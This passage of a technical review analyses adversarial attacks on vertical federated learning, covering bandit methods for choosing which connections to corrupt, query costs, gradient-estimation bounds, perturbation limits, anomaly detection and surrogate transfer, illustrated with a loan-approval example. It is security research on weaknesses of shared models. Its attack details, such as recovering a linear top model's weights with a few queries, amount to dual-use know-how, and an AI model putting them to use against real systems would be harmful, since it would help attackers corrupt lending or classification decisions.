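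The comparison with plain Thompson sampling probably makes E-TS look better than it is. If 750 rounds are spread evenly over 21 pairs, each pair gets about 36 trials. With the variance above, a pair averaging 0.30 would get a higher guess than one averaging 0.40 about a third of the time. But if the 128 samples in each batch succeed or fail independently, the average over 36 batches would typically be within one percentage point of the true ASR. Plain Thompson sampling keeps exploring because its formula assumes far noisier rewards than the attack produces. Gupta and colleagues include an adjustable factor in the variance, and using it to reduce the variance would have made plain Thompson sampling a stronger baseline.

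### The length of the warm-up

On FashionMNIST, Yao and colleagues tried warm-ups of 20, 80, 200 and 1,000 rounds. With 20, E-TS settled on an inferior pair. Twenty rounds cannot cover all 21 pairs, and the attacker drops any untried pair when the warm-up ends because its record is zero. With 200 or 1,000 rounds, E-TS lost much of its advantage, since it behaves exactly like plain Thompson sampling until the warm-up ends.

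Yao and colleagues recommend between $2N$ and $5N$ warm-up rounds, based on numerical tests with 100 and 500 arms. With 100 arms, 150 rounds led to an inferior arm and 200 gave the best result. Choosing two of seven connections would therefore take 42 to 105 rounds, and choosing three of 28 would take at least 6,552. The attacker has to run the loop on a whole batch in each round.

### Thousands of sets

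Yao and colleagues also divided FashionMNIST among 16 and 28 parties, which gave between 120 and 3,276 possible sets of parties to corrupt. E-TS beat random choice and plain Thompson sampling each time, and its lead over plain Thompson sampling grew with the number of sets. The largest test ran for about 35 epochs. If each epoch had 25 rounds, as in the main FashionMNIST experiment, the attacker could have tried at most 27% of the 3,276 sets. In that case, E-TS may have done well by settling quickly on a good set rather than finding the best one.

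Yao and colleagues simulated rewards instead of running attacks for 11,440 and 12,870 arms (seven or eight of 16 connections), citing limited computing power and time. They assigned the arms average rewards from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, repeated this list until they had enough arms, and added one best arm with an average of 1. Each reward was a random draw with a variance of 0.1, restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Over 100,000 rounds, E-TS accumulated much less regret than plain Thompson sampling.

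These simulations are weak evidence about real attacks. About 114 of the 11,440 arms have an average reward of 0.99, so an attacker can do almost perfectly without finding the best arm. The rewards are also so noisy that nearly every arm would produce values close to 1 over 100,000 rounds. Almost all arms would therefore count as competitive, and the regret bound gives no reason to expect E-TS to do better. Its advantage here more likely comes from dropping arms after a few poor results, which works well when so many good arms remain.

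Treating every set as a separate arm also wastes information. There are 3,276 ways to choose three of 28 parties, but many of these sets overlap, so a good result with parties 1, 7 and 12 suggests trying other sets that include party 7. Some combinatorial bandit methods use such overlaps. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) estimates each member's value from the set's total reward, assuming that this total is the sum of the members' rewards. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits with Linear Space Complexity*, allow non-additive rewards and avoid storing a separate entry for every set. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a new member adds less to a large set than to a smaller one within it.

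The parties' contributions to attack success rate (ASR) don't always add up or diminish. For example, the model may reject an applicant with a logit of −0.7 when two parties' embeddings can each raise the logit by 0.4. Altering one embedding leaves the applicant rejected, but altering both gets the loan approved, so the second party adds more to ASR than the first. The attacker could instead use the average change in the logit as its reward, since it can compute this from the probabilities and the changes add up in this example.

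### Whether an attacker could switch between connections

The attacker alters messages on only two of the seven connections at a time, but to compare all 21 pairs it must be able to alter messages on any of the seven. Yao and colleagues attribute the limit of two to bandwidth and computing power. Bandwidth is not a convincing reason when an embedding has 16 numbers, or even 512. Computing power is more plausible, because the attacker has to search for perturbations while the server waits, and more connections mean longer embeddings to search over.

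In many systems, gaining access to a connection would be the hard part. If each one requires a separate break-in or a stolen key, an attacker who can reach all seven has little reason to use only two. An attacker who can reach only two has nothing to learn, because that pair is its only arm. Switching makes the most sense when a single weak point exposes every connection, such as a compromised gateway that relays readings from many sensors.

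Other attacks on vertical federated learning assume a fixed attacker. In Tan and colleagues' threat model, a compromised passive party can change only its own contribution. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) also assumes one malicious party, and objects that heavy querying is costly and "inevitably alerts the service provider". A server that doesn't monitor queries might not notice, but the objection is particularly relevant to E-TS because the attacker has to run many unsuccessful attacks during the warm-up. If the operator notices and changes the system, the averages the attacker has learned may no longer apply.

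An attacker who plans to bribe or hack one organisation faces a related choice, but usually has to choose before seeing any rewards. It could target the party it believes holds the most informative features, though the outer strips of FashionMNIST suggest that such guesses can be wrong.

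## How many queries an attack needs

An outside attacker who is still learning which connections to alter has to attack a whole batch of samples in every round, and each of those attacks takes many queries, so the total can reach millions. Papers often report a single query budget, which may apply to one stage of an attack, to a whole sample, or to the preparation of an embedding for later use, so a budget of 120 in one paper can allow more queries than a budget of 600 in another.

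### Per step, per sample and for the whole campaign

Yao and colleagues don't state how many test queries their loop makes per step. With 50, as assumed earlier, a step costs 51 queries including the success check, and a limit of 2,000 queries per sample allows

$$\left\lfloor \frac{2000}{51} \right\rfloor = 39$$

full steps. These take 1,989 queries. One of the remaining 11 can check the last update, but the other ten are too few for another estimate. An attack that succeeds after $k$ updates costs $51k + 1$ queries, so five updates cost 256. The attacker can also trade accuracy for more steps: 20 test queries per estimate would allow 95 steps, and 200 would allow nine.

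The limit of 2,000 queries applies to each sample. In Yao and colleagues' tests on FashionMNIST, the attack success rate (ASR) generally rose as the limit increased. Qiu and colleagues use "query budget" to mean the 600 queries used to prepare one reusable embedding.

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attack ordinary image classifiers with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps. They alter the unfinished image at six points and allow up to 60 or 120 queries at each, so a budget of 120 means up to 720 queries per image. Theoretical work can also be unclear about what counts as a query. In their analysis, Javeri and colleagues equate the number of queries with the number of optimisation steps, although their estimator needs at least two loss values per step.

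The query limit for a whole campaign is the limit per sample times the number of samples. The table gives this total for the warm-up in Yao and colleagues' experiments, when the attacker is still trying out pairs of connections.

| Dataset | Warm-up rounds | Samples per round | Samples in total | Most queries possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 50 | 32 | 1,600 | 3.2 million |
| Real-Sim | 50 | 512 | 25,600 | 51.2 million |
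| FashionMNIST | 80 | 128 | 10,240 | 20.48 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 32 | 2,560 | 5.12 million |
| Caltech-7 | 80 | 16 | 1,280 | 2.56 million |
| IMDB film reviews | 40 | 64 | 2,560 | 5.12 million |

The last column is an upper bound, because successful attacks stop early. The actual number of queries may still be close to it when most attacks fail, since a failed attack uses every query it is allowed. If the attack succeeded on 30% of the FashionMNIST samples during the warm-up, the other 70% alone would take about 14 million queries.

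The attacker also needs enough samples. A lender that receives 100 loan applications a day would take more than three months to supply 10,240 of them, however fast its server answers.

### Spreading the cost over later uses

An attacker who prepares a contribution in advance can reuse it without further queries. One of Qiu and colleagues' embeddings takes 600 queries to prepare, which averages 0.6 per applicant if the attacker uses it on 1,000 applicants. Running the loop separately for each applicant, at 256 queries each, would take 256,000. The prepared embedding requires fewer queries in total from the third applicant onwards.

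The comparison is less favourable if the embedding often fails or if the attacker needs several embeddings. Qiu and colleagues got airplanes classified as automobiles 57% of the time. At that rate, 600 queries spread over 1,000 uses come to about 1.05 queries per success. A full set of ten-class embeddings takes 54,000 queries, which would come to 54 per use over the same 1,000 uses.

The warm-up for choosing connections also takes queries up front that are spread over later attacks. Even 20.48 million queries would add only about 20 per sample if the attacker went on to attack another million samples. The warm-up would never be worthwhile for someone who wants only a handful of loans approved.

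### Why more numbers take more queries

A query gives the attacker one loss value for its chosen label, while the gradient for an embedding of $d$ numbers consists of $d$ unknown slopes, so longer embeddings should need more queries. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that methods of searching without gradients go back to the 1950s and 1960s. These methods came without bounds showing how the number of queries depends on the dimension, which is the number of values to adjust. The survey presents the analysis that Nesterov and V. Spokoiny gave in a 2011 preprint.

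Their estimator needs two loss values, one at the current perturbation $\eta$ and one a small distance $\mu$ away in a random direction $u$:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\eta + \mu u) - L(\eta)}{\mu}\,u.$$

Like the estimate from natural evolution strategies (NES), $\hat g$ is right on average for the smoothed loss. But its average squared length is about $d$ times that of the true gradient $g$, because most of a random direction points sideways, where moving hardly changes the loss. This extra length forces the attacker to take small steps. If $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of the loss, a step of size $s$ against $\hat g$ changes the loss by at most

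$$-s\, g\cdot\hat g + \frac{\kappa s^2}{2}\,\|\hat g\|^2.$$

When $\mu$ is tiny, the average of this expression is about

$$-s\,\|g\|^2 + \frac{\kappa s^2 d}{2}\,\|g\|^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = 1/(\kappa d)$. The attacker can then expect the loss to fall by at least $\|g\|^2/(2\kappa d)$. With the exact gradient it could count on $\|g\|^2/(2\kappa)$, so a step based on two queries guarantees only $1/d$ as much progress.

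Averaging over several directions allows larger steps. With $n$ queries per step, made in pairs of opposite directions as in NES, the factor $d$ becomes $1 + 2(d+1)/n$. The table uses $n = 50$, not counting the success check.

| Numbers the attacker changes | Example | Progress compared with an exact step | Queries to match one exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | One party's embedding in Qiu and colleagues' tests | 60% | 84 |
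| 1,024 | Two parties' embeddings of a film review | 2.4% | 2,100 |
| 268,203 | A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels | 0.009% | about 536,000 |

With 39 steps per sample, an attacker who changes 16 numbers is guaranteed, on average, as much progress as about 23 exact steps would guarantee. Changing 1,024 numbers instead reduces the guarantee to slightly less than that of one exact step.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) proves that, in the worst case, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ steps with two loss values each, and that this many steps suffice. Using more values per step reduces the number of steps proportionally, so the total number of queries stays about the same.

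The two loss values must belong to the same sample. If the attacker gets only one value per sample, the number of queries grows at least as fast as $d^2$. This would happen to an attacker preparing a reusable embedding if the lender answered only one query about each person, because the attacker would have to compare the losses of different people. Ignoring constants, the attacker would need at least 16 times as many queries as with two values per sample for an embedding of 16 numbers, and at least 1,024 times as many for an embedding of 1,024.

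These results assume that the loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Nesterov and Spokoiny's analysis also requires the gradient to change gradually and the search to start within a known distance of the best perturbation. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* instead assumes a limit on how steep the loss can be. The loan example meets these conditions because its top model applies a logistic function to a weighted sum and the attacker uses the cross-entropy. A top model with several layers generally doesn't have a convex loss.

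Without convexity, the known guarantees are weaker. For a search on an undefended model, Javeri and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of steps that grows with $d^3$. The bound concerns the average size of the gradient during the search, and a real attack may need far fewer steps.

The loss of a network with ReLUs has kinks, and smoothing it can itself lengthen the search. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves that ordinary gradient descent on a randomly smoothed function can take a number of steps that rises strongly with the dimension. This holds even for simple convex functions and when the search starts close to a point where the gradient almost vanishes.

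All these bounds describe a search for a point where the loss is lowest or its gradient nearly vanishes. An attacker only needs the label to change, and more numbers can bring that moment closer. If the attacker may change each number by up to $r$, and the slopes are $g_1, \ldots, g_d$, the loss can fall by roughly

$$r\,(|g_1| + \cdots + |g_d|).$$

If each number in the embedding can change by up to 0.3 and the loss has a slope of 0.1 for each, the largest possible reduction in the loss is 0.48 for 16 numbers and 30.7 for 1,024. A short embedding takes fewer queries to search, but it may not contain any perturbation that works. With a long one, the attacker may succeed after achieving only a small part of the possible reduction.

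### Measurements in vertical federated learning

Yao and colleagues' measurements fit this second effect. They recorded the average number of queries needed to succeed on half of the samples in Credit and Real-Sim, each divided among seven parties. Each additional corrupted party gave the attacker more numbers to search, but the attack needed fewer queries as the number of corrupted parties rose from one to seven, evidently because the extra influence outweighed the larger search.

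When Yao and colleagues divided Real-Sim among ten parties instead of seven, an attack that corrupted the same number of parties needed more queries. They attribute this to each party having fewer features. Two corrupted parties hold 29% of the features when there are seven parties and 20% when there are ten.

An attack that needs fewer queries per sample doesn't necessarily need fewer in total. In this test, the warm-up lasted two rounds for every possible set of corrupted parties. With seven parties, there are seven ways to corrupt one and 35 ways to corrupt three, so the warm-up grows from 14 rounds to 70. An attacker who corrupts three parties instead of one would have to cut its queries per sample by four fifths just to keep the total number of warm-up queries the same.

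Yao and colleagues also tried three top models on Real-Sim. The standard one had three layers and one dropout layer, which randomly switches off part of the network during training so that it relies less on any single input. Adding three more layers unexpectedly reduced the number of queries the attack needed. Adding a second dropout layer to the deeper model increased it, without lowering the model's accuracy of 97%. The effect of depth is less certain, because one deeper design is not much evidence about deep models in general.

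The paper also concludes that simpler datasets need fewer queries. Credit and Real-Sim are weak evidence for this, because Credit has 23 features and Real-Sim has 20,958, and their models also differ. The whole test used a perturbation budget $\beta$ of 0.8. At the default of 0.3, the attack would probably need more queries and might never succeed on some samples.

Qiu and colleagues measured how the success of a reusable embedding depends on the number of queries used to prepare it. They gave the attacker 30% of the features and varied the number of queries from 200 to 1,200. On company bankruptcy data, the ASR was close to 100% at 200 queries and showed no clear trend after that. Since 200 was the smallest number they tried, fewer might have been enough. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose until about 1,000 queries and then levelled off.

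The dimension cannot explain this difference, because the attacker controlled 16 numbers in both cases. Qiu and colleagues again cite the split images, and also the larger number of classes. They suspect that the ASR stopped rising because the attacker had too few features, in which case more queries would not help. Their default of 600 queries is well below the point where the CIFAR-10 curve flattens, so a larger query budget might have somewhat raised the CIFAR-10 success rates in their other experiments.

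### Query counts for central image models

Researchers have measured query counts much more thoroughly for ordinary image classifiers, where the attacker controls the whole input. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested five attacks that use a model's scores. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image and change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack on undefended models, with the success rate in brackets.

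| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 115 (100%) | 74 (100%) |
| SignHunter | 213 (100%) | 314 (100%) |
| Bandit | 213 (100%) | 428 (99.6%) |
| NES | 347 (99.5%) | 1,406 (99.3%) |
| ZO-signSGD | 371 (94.6%) | 1,615 (79.2%) |

NES and ZO-signSGD estimate a gradient from scratch at every step. Bandit reuses information from earlier steps and exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient component, and Square Attack uses random search. NES used 30 queries per estimate on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, and it typically succeeded after about 12 steps on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet.

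These query counts grow much more slowly with input size than worst-case theory suggests. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, yet NES needed only about four times as many queries, and Square Attack needed fewer. The models and classes also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The ImageNet counts range from 74 to 1,615 depending on the search method. Square Attack's lead might shrink on embeddings, because its square patches don't suit them.

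The number of queries also depends on the experimental conditions. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the permitted change per pixel value, Square Attack's average on ImageNet fell from 74 queries to 20. When they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each value, the average rose to 1,264. On CIFAR-10, switching the network to VGG-16 raised the count from 115 to 261. Javeri and colleagues used the same attack, the same type of ImageNet model and the same 5% limit per pixel value, but averaged 134 queries instead of 74.

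Averages over successful attacks can also make a method seem to need fewer queries than it does. Javeri and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,000 queries. In their test of Bandit on CIFAR-10 with a limit on overall length, 82.7% of attacks succeeded, using an average of 546 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries, and 98.8% of attacks succeeded, using an average of 961. Much of the gap probably comes from difficult images, which count as failures under the lower limit and so are left out of the average.

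Failed attacks also use queries, but the average of 1,615 reported for ZO-signSGD on ImageNet counts only successful ones. In that test, 20.8% of the attacks failed. If each failed attack used all 10,000 queries, the average was about 3,360 queries per image attacked, or 4,240 per success.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues report the maximum number of queries per image rather than the average. Their best unguided attack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.8% with up to 360 queries per image and to 10.3% with up to 720. They rely on the diffusion model to keep the image natural and place no final limit on the change to each pixel, so these results don't show that the attack is more efficient than Square Attack.

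None of these counts predicts how many queries an attack on a vertical federation would need, for several reasons. Square Attack's 74 queries change the label of one image, while Qiu and colleagues' 200 or 1,000 produce an embedding for many people. Qiu and colleagues also require a particular target class, whereas Javeri and colleagues accept any wrong label, which is easier. Yao and colleagues count the queries needed to reach a 50% success rate, while the image attacks usually succeed on nearly every image.

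The permitted changes have no common scale either. An image attack may move a pixel value by 5% of a fixed range, Yao and colleagues' limit depends on the embedding, and Qiu and colleagues set no limit. Even with the same limit, the embeddings from honest parties in a federation may keep the prediction from changing, however many queries the attacker makes.

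## How this differs from a white-box attack on one central model

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker has a copy of the whole model and controls the whole input $x$. It computes the exact gradient of the loss for its target label with respect to every feature, moves each feature by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the permitted limit, and repeats:

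$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the cutting back. All the trials run on the attacker's own computer, so it makes no queries to anyone. The model's owner sees only the finished input.

The loop that Yao and colleagues use in vertical federated learning has the same structure as PGD's, but their attacker has to estimate gradients, can change only part of the input, and must run its trials on a system that others operate. These differences don't always occur together, as the table shows.

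| Attack | Gradients | Numbers the attacker can change | Where the trials run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a central model | Exact | All | Attacker's own computer |
| Score-based attack on an online classifier | Estimated | All | Provider's server |
| White-box attack by one party in VFL | Exact | Its own | Attacker's own computer |
| Loss-only attack in VFL | Estimated | Its own | Federation's server |

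The white-box attack by one party is unrealistic but useful for comparison, since it separates the effect of lacking gradients from the effect of controlling only some of the features.

### What it costs to estimate the gradient

How much the attacker loses by estimating gradients depends on the top model. In the loan example the top model is linear (its logit is a weighted sum of the embeddings), so the attacker can recover the weights on its own embedding with only a few queries. It converts each returned probability $p$ back into a logit with $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising the first number in its embedding by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.015, so that number's weight is 1.5. Raising the second by 0.01 lowers the logit by 0.02, so its weight is −2.

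This takes $d+1$ queries for an embedding of $d$ numbers, including one for the unaltered embedding, so an embedding of 16 numbers takes 17 queries. The attacker makes the measurement only once because the weights are the same for every applicant. The measurement requires probabilities with enough decimal places.

In vertical logistic regression, the attacker doesn't even need these queries. In the protocol Pang and colleagues describe, each party applies its own weights to its features, so the attacker already knows which direction to move each feature.

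A top model with several layers is harder to attack this way. Its slopes change as the attacker changes its own embedding, and they depend on the honest parties' embeddings, so the attacker has to estimate them again at each step and for each applicant.

### A limit that more queries cannot raise

Let $z_0$ be the logit before the attack and $w_i$ the weight on the attacker's $i$-th number. If the attacker may change each number by at most $r$, the logit of a linear top model becomes

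$$z = z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \eta_i, \qquad |\eta_i| \le r.$$

Each term in the sum is at most $r|w_i|$, and it reaches this value when the attacker moves the number by the full $r$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The largest possible shift is therefore

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le r} (z - z_0) = r \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

The sum covers only the attacker's numbers. The formula does not depend on how the attacker finds its perturbation, so neither exact gradients nor a larger query budget can raise the limit.

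Suppose the bank's number in the loan example is −1.0 instead of −0.6. The financial company still starts from (0.2, −0.1) and may change each number by 0.3. The logit before the attack is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.182 for "approve". The largest shift is

$$0.3\,(1.5 + 2) = 1.05,$$

which brings the logit to −0.45 and the probability to 0.389. The model still rejects the applicant. An attacker with exact gradients would end at the same embedding, (0.5, −0.4), as one that had used four test queries to find the signs of the slopes.

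An attacker who could also change the bank's number by up to 0.3 would have a largest shift of

$$0.3\,(1.5 + 2 + 2) = 1.65.$$

The logit would then be 0.15 and the probability 0.537, enough for approval. The attacker needs four queries because it has no gradients, and it fails to get the loan approved because it can change only some of the features.

The limit on perturbation size also caps the attack success rate. If the company's embedding is the same for everyone, its strongest perturbation contributes 1.55 to the logit, while the bank contributes twice its own number. The attack can therefore succeed only if the bank's number is above −0.775. If a quarter of the rejected applicants are below that, the attack success rate cannot exceed 75%, no matter how many queries the attacker makes. To get the applicant at −1.0 approved, the attacker would need a limit that allows changing each number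 by more than 0.43, or control of the bank's embedding as well.

Pang and colleagues use a related bound to explain why a party with more features is more dangerous. They limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of each separate change, and the largest shift is then

$$r\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2}.$$

If all features had equal weights, a party with four times as many features could shift the output twice as far under a limit on the L2 norm of the whole change, and four times as far under a limit on the change to each feature. In the paper's models, the average weight per feature was roughly the same for both parties, so the party with more features could shift the output further.

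The weights matter as well as the number of features. Qiu and colleagues tested a classifier for Android apps that combined a text description with a table of permissions and similar data. Their replay attack, in which the attacker reuses an embedding saved from another sample, succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker held the table but 22.05% of the time when it held the text. They conclude that the table was much more important to the model. Their generation attack, which optimises the embedding and has no perturbation budget, succeeded 100% of the time with either. In all these tests the attacker had also interfered with training.

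### When the top model is not linear

A nonlinear top model also has a limit for each applicant, namely the highest target probability that any permitted perturbation can produce:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le r} \; p_t(h_a + \eta,\; h_b).$$

There is generally no simple formula for the largest possible shift in the logit. If the slope of the logit with respect to the attacker's $i$-th number never exceeds $G_i$ in absolute value within the permitted range, the shift cannot exceed $r\sum_i G_i$. The largest shift may be much smaller than this bound, because the slopes may not all be steep at the same point.

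The honest party's embedding can also remove the attacker's influence entirely. Suppose the top model passes the weighted sum from the loan example through a ReLU before scoring the applicant. If the bank sends −1.0, the sum is at most −0.45 under any permitted perturbation. The ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so the company cannot change the score.

If the bank sends −0.6, the sum starts at −0.7 and the attacker could raise it to 0.35. But the gradient at the starting point is zero, so PGD would stay there. An attacker who estimates the gradient from widely spaced test embeddings might find a useful perturbation, because some of those embeddings could make the sum positive. An exact gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacker reaches the limit, and an estimated one can occasionally work better.

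Such a limit may explain why raising the perturbation budget $\beta$ above 0.3 hardly helped Yao and colleagues' attack on FashionMNIST, where the top model had eight convolutional layers. In a linear two-class model, by contrast, doubling the permitted change doubles the largest shift. Another possible explanation is that the search may not have reached the larger perturbations, because the query budget stayed the same while $\beta$ increased. Testing a white-box attacker on the same embeddings would help distinguish these explanations.

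### Why adding parties can make an attack harder or easier

Two findings about the number of parties seem to conflict. Yao and colleagues needed more queries when they divided the same data among more parties, while Qiu and colleagues found that the attack success rate held steady or rose. The condition for a successful attack on a linear top model helps to reconcile them. Writing $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the weights on the attacker's and the honest parties' embeddings, the attacker turns a rejection into an approval if

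$$w_a \cdot h_a + r\sum_{i}|w_{a,i}| \;>\; -\,w_b \cdot h_b.$$

The left side is the most that the attacker can contribute, and the right side is the strength of the honest evidence for rejection.

In Yao and colleagues' test, each party's share of the features shrank as the number of parties grew, so an attacker who corrupted a fixed number of parties could contribute less, while the honest parties held more of the evidence. An attack can need more queries under these conditions before it becomes impossible. If the bank's number is −0.6, the financial company needs two thirds of its largest shift to win approval. At −0.75 it needs 95%, so its search has to come much closer to the best perturbation.

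An attacker with a smaller share of the features is less likely to succeed, even with exact gradients. In Pang and colleagues' white-box experiments, the success rate in creating dominating inputs fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as they divided the features among more parties. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 98.9% with two parties to 51.2% with three and 49.3% with five.

Qiu and colleagues instead kept the attacker's share at 10%. The largest other party held 90% of the features with two parties, but only 10% with ten. The attacker's features stayed the same, so its maximum contribution did not necessarily fall, while the honest side may have become weaker.

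Dividing the honest features among several parties can weaken them, even though together they still make up 90% of the total, because Qiu and colleagues used a separate neural network for each party. In a fully linear model, the division would make no difference, since the contributions would add up to the same sum. On CIFAR-10, one network given 90% of an image can recognise most objects by itself. When nine networks are each given a strip about three pixels wide, they compress their strips separately, and the top model must identify the object from their combined outputs.

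In the loan example, this would be like replacing a bank that contributes −2.0 to the logit with several smaller lenders that together contribute −1.2. The financial company can contribute up to 1.55, so its attack would succeed only after the replacement.

Qiu and colleagues offer their explanation about the strongest rival as speculation. A direct test would fix the attacker's share of the features at, say, 10% and the strongest rival's at 50%, and divide the rest among more and more parties. If their explanation is right, the attack success rate should change little.

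### Trials that others can see

Every trial in a loss-only attack is a joint prediction, to which the other parties must contribute their embeddings for the same person. Unlike a customer of an online image classifier, the attacker therefore cannot choose the whole input. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) notes that black-box attacks in VFL may face "unique restrictions on input access", but also mentions advantages in information exchange. For instance, an insider usually knows its own bottom model, while a customer of an online classifier has no comparable knowledge of the model.

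The operator can also refuse to answer. In the system Tan and colleagues consider, the active party computes the predicted label, then uses an anomaly detector to check whether the combined embedding is normal. If it isn't, every party receives a refusal instead of the label. The attacker loses that trial's feedback, and the active party learns that something is wrong.

The attacker cannot reliably predict from its own embedding whether the detector will flag it, because the detector examines all parties' embeddings together. The detector's most accurate version compares them with normal samples of the same class. If a perturbation changes the prediction from "reject" to "approve", the detector compares the applicant with approved applicants, among whom the bank's honest number may be unusual. Tan and colleagues found that embeddings from earlier attacks often differed so much from normal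 ones that the detector caught them, which lowered the attack success rate.

How closely others can monitor the attacker depends on the system. Qiu and colleagues argue that privacy protections hide the attacker's embedding at prediction time, so others can inspect only the output. The detector in Tan and colleagues' system needs to see the embeddings, so it wouldn't work under those protections.

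The attacker also does not know the honest embeddings. Loss values partly make up for this, because a returned loss already includes the embeddings' effect, whereas a white-box attacker needs the embeddings themselves to compute its gradient. The black-box attacker can therefore adapt to the bank's number without learning it, provided that the number stays the same until the final prediction.

Exact gradients are of little use if the honest participants' data change after the attacker has used them. Pang and colleagues created adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step white-box attack, and combined the attacker's part with many different victim records. Across six datasets, these examples produced the target label for 42.29% of the records on average, about the same as random inputs (42.70%). Dominating inputs, also made with white-box access but optimised against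 several victim records, reached 82.39%.

In vertical federated learning, more than one party may attack at once. When both parties in an MNIST test submitted dominating inputs, one attacker controlled about 70% of the predictions and the other controlled the rest. Each had prepared its input assuming the other would be honest. PGD on a central model doesn't face this competition, because the attacker controls every feature.

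### Exact and estimated gradients on the same features

To isolate the effect of missing gradients, a study would have to compare a loss-only attacker with a white-box attacker confined to the same features. Both would need the same samples, data from the honest parties and perturbation budget. A comparison with PGD on a complete input would mix the effect of missing gradients with the effect of controlling only some of the features. Yao and colleagues compare different ways of choosing connections, and Qiu and colleagues compare their attacks with simpler manipulations, so neither study isolates the effect of missing gradients.

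Pang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They made dominating inputs from the same party's features using both exact and estimated gradients. The table shows the results for the version that limits how far each feature may change. The success rate again uses the 95% test, and the average control is the share of the victim's records that received the target label, averaged over all the attacker's inputs.

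| Dataset | Success rate, exact | Success rate, estimated | Average control, exact | Average control, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 42.8% | 40.0% | 75.44% | 73.30% |
| Credit | 87.6% | 54.1% | 93.88% | 93.86% |
| Vehicle | 87.9% | 87.1% | 85.13% | 83.14% |
| MNIST | 34.5% | 33.9% | 90.91% | 85.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 91.3% | 98.45% | 98.15% |

Estimating gradients made little difference in most cases. The large drop in the success rate on Credit is misleading, because the average control hardly changed. Many inputs were probably close to the 95% threshold, so small changes could decide whether they passed. Credit also uses vertical logistic regression, where the attacker already knows which way to move its features.

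The gap was sometimes larger without a limit on the changes. The success rate fell from 65.1% to 45.2% on NUS-WIDE and from 92.9% to 78.8% on MNIST, but by no more than two percentage points on the other three datasets.

With the limit in place and a stricter threshold of 99%, estimated gradients gave a higher success rate on NUS-WIDE than exact ones (32.8% versus 22.0%). Pang and colleagues suggest that the estimates were somewhat larger than the true gradients, which made the search converge faster. An attacker with exact gradients could have submitted the same inputs, so its search must have stopped short of the best possible result. The white-box success rates may therefore be lower than the highest rates the attacker could achieve.

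The comparison probably understates the difficulty of an attack that uses only loss values. Pang and colleagues estimate only the saliency score, which measures the victim's influence, and don't explain how the black-box attacker obtains the slopes of the target-label loss for its own features. An attacker with only loss values would have to estimate those slopes too, and on CIFAR-10 there are thousands per sample.

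## Attacks when no loss value is returned

A party that gets no answers from the server can train a surrogate model to imitate the top model, find a perturbation that works on the surrogate, and send it to the real system without testing it there first. How well this works gives a rough idea of how much the loss value helps an attacker.

### Why a perturbation can transfer

A perturbation transfers if it also fools a model other than the one the attacker used to find it. Perturbations often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns, so a change that lowers one model's loss tends to lower the other's.

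Suppose the attacker moves each number in its embedding by $r$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss. If the real loss has slopes $g_1, \ldots, g_d$ and is nearly linear, it changes by about

$$-r\left(\sum_{i \in A}|g_i| - \sum_{i \notin A}|g_i|\right),$$

where $A$ is the set of numbers for which the two models' slopes have the same sign. The real loss falls if the numbers in $A$ account for more than half of the total of all $|g_i|$, so even a crude surrogate may be good enough.

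In the loan example, if the surrogate has the correct sign for both numbers, the financial company sends (0.5, −0.4) and wins approval without any test queries. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the second number, the company sends (0.5, 0.2) instead. The logit then falls from −0.7 to −0.85, and the probability of approval falls from 0.332 to 0.299. The company can't detect this mistake because it doesn't see the probabilities. If it did, it could notice the drop after one query and reverse the second change.

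Attackers also cannot easily predict which surrogate will work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether a more robust surrogate produces perturbations that transfer better. It ranks 68 image classifiers with built-in defences by robustness, takes one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking, and attacks the other models with nine methods. The paper concludes from correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 that robustness is not a significant factor, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

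### What the surrogate cannot see

A surrogate for an ordinary classifier normally takes the whole input. In VFL it usually has only the attacker's features, and this can give it the wrong signs however much labelled data the attacker has. The real logit in the loan example is

$$z = 1.5a_1 - 2a_2 + 2b,$$

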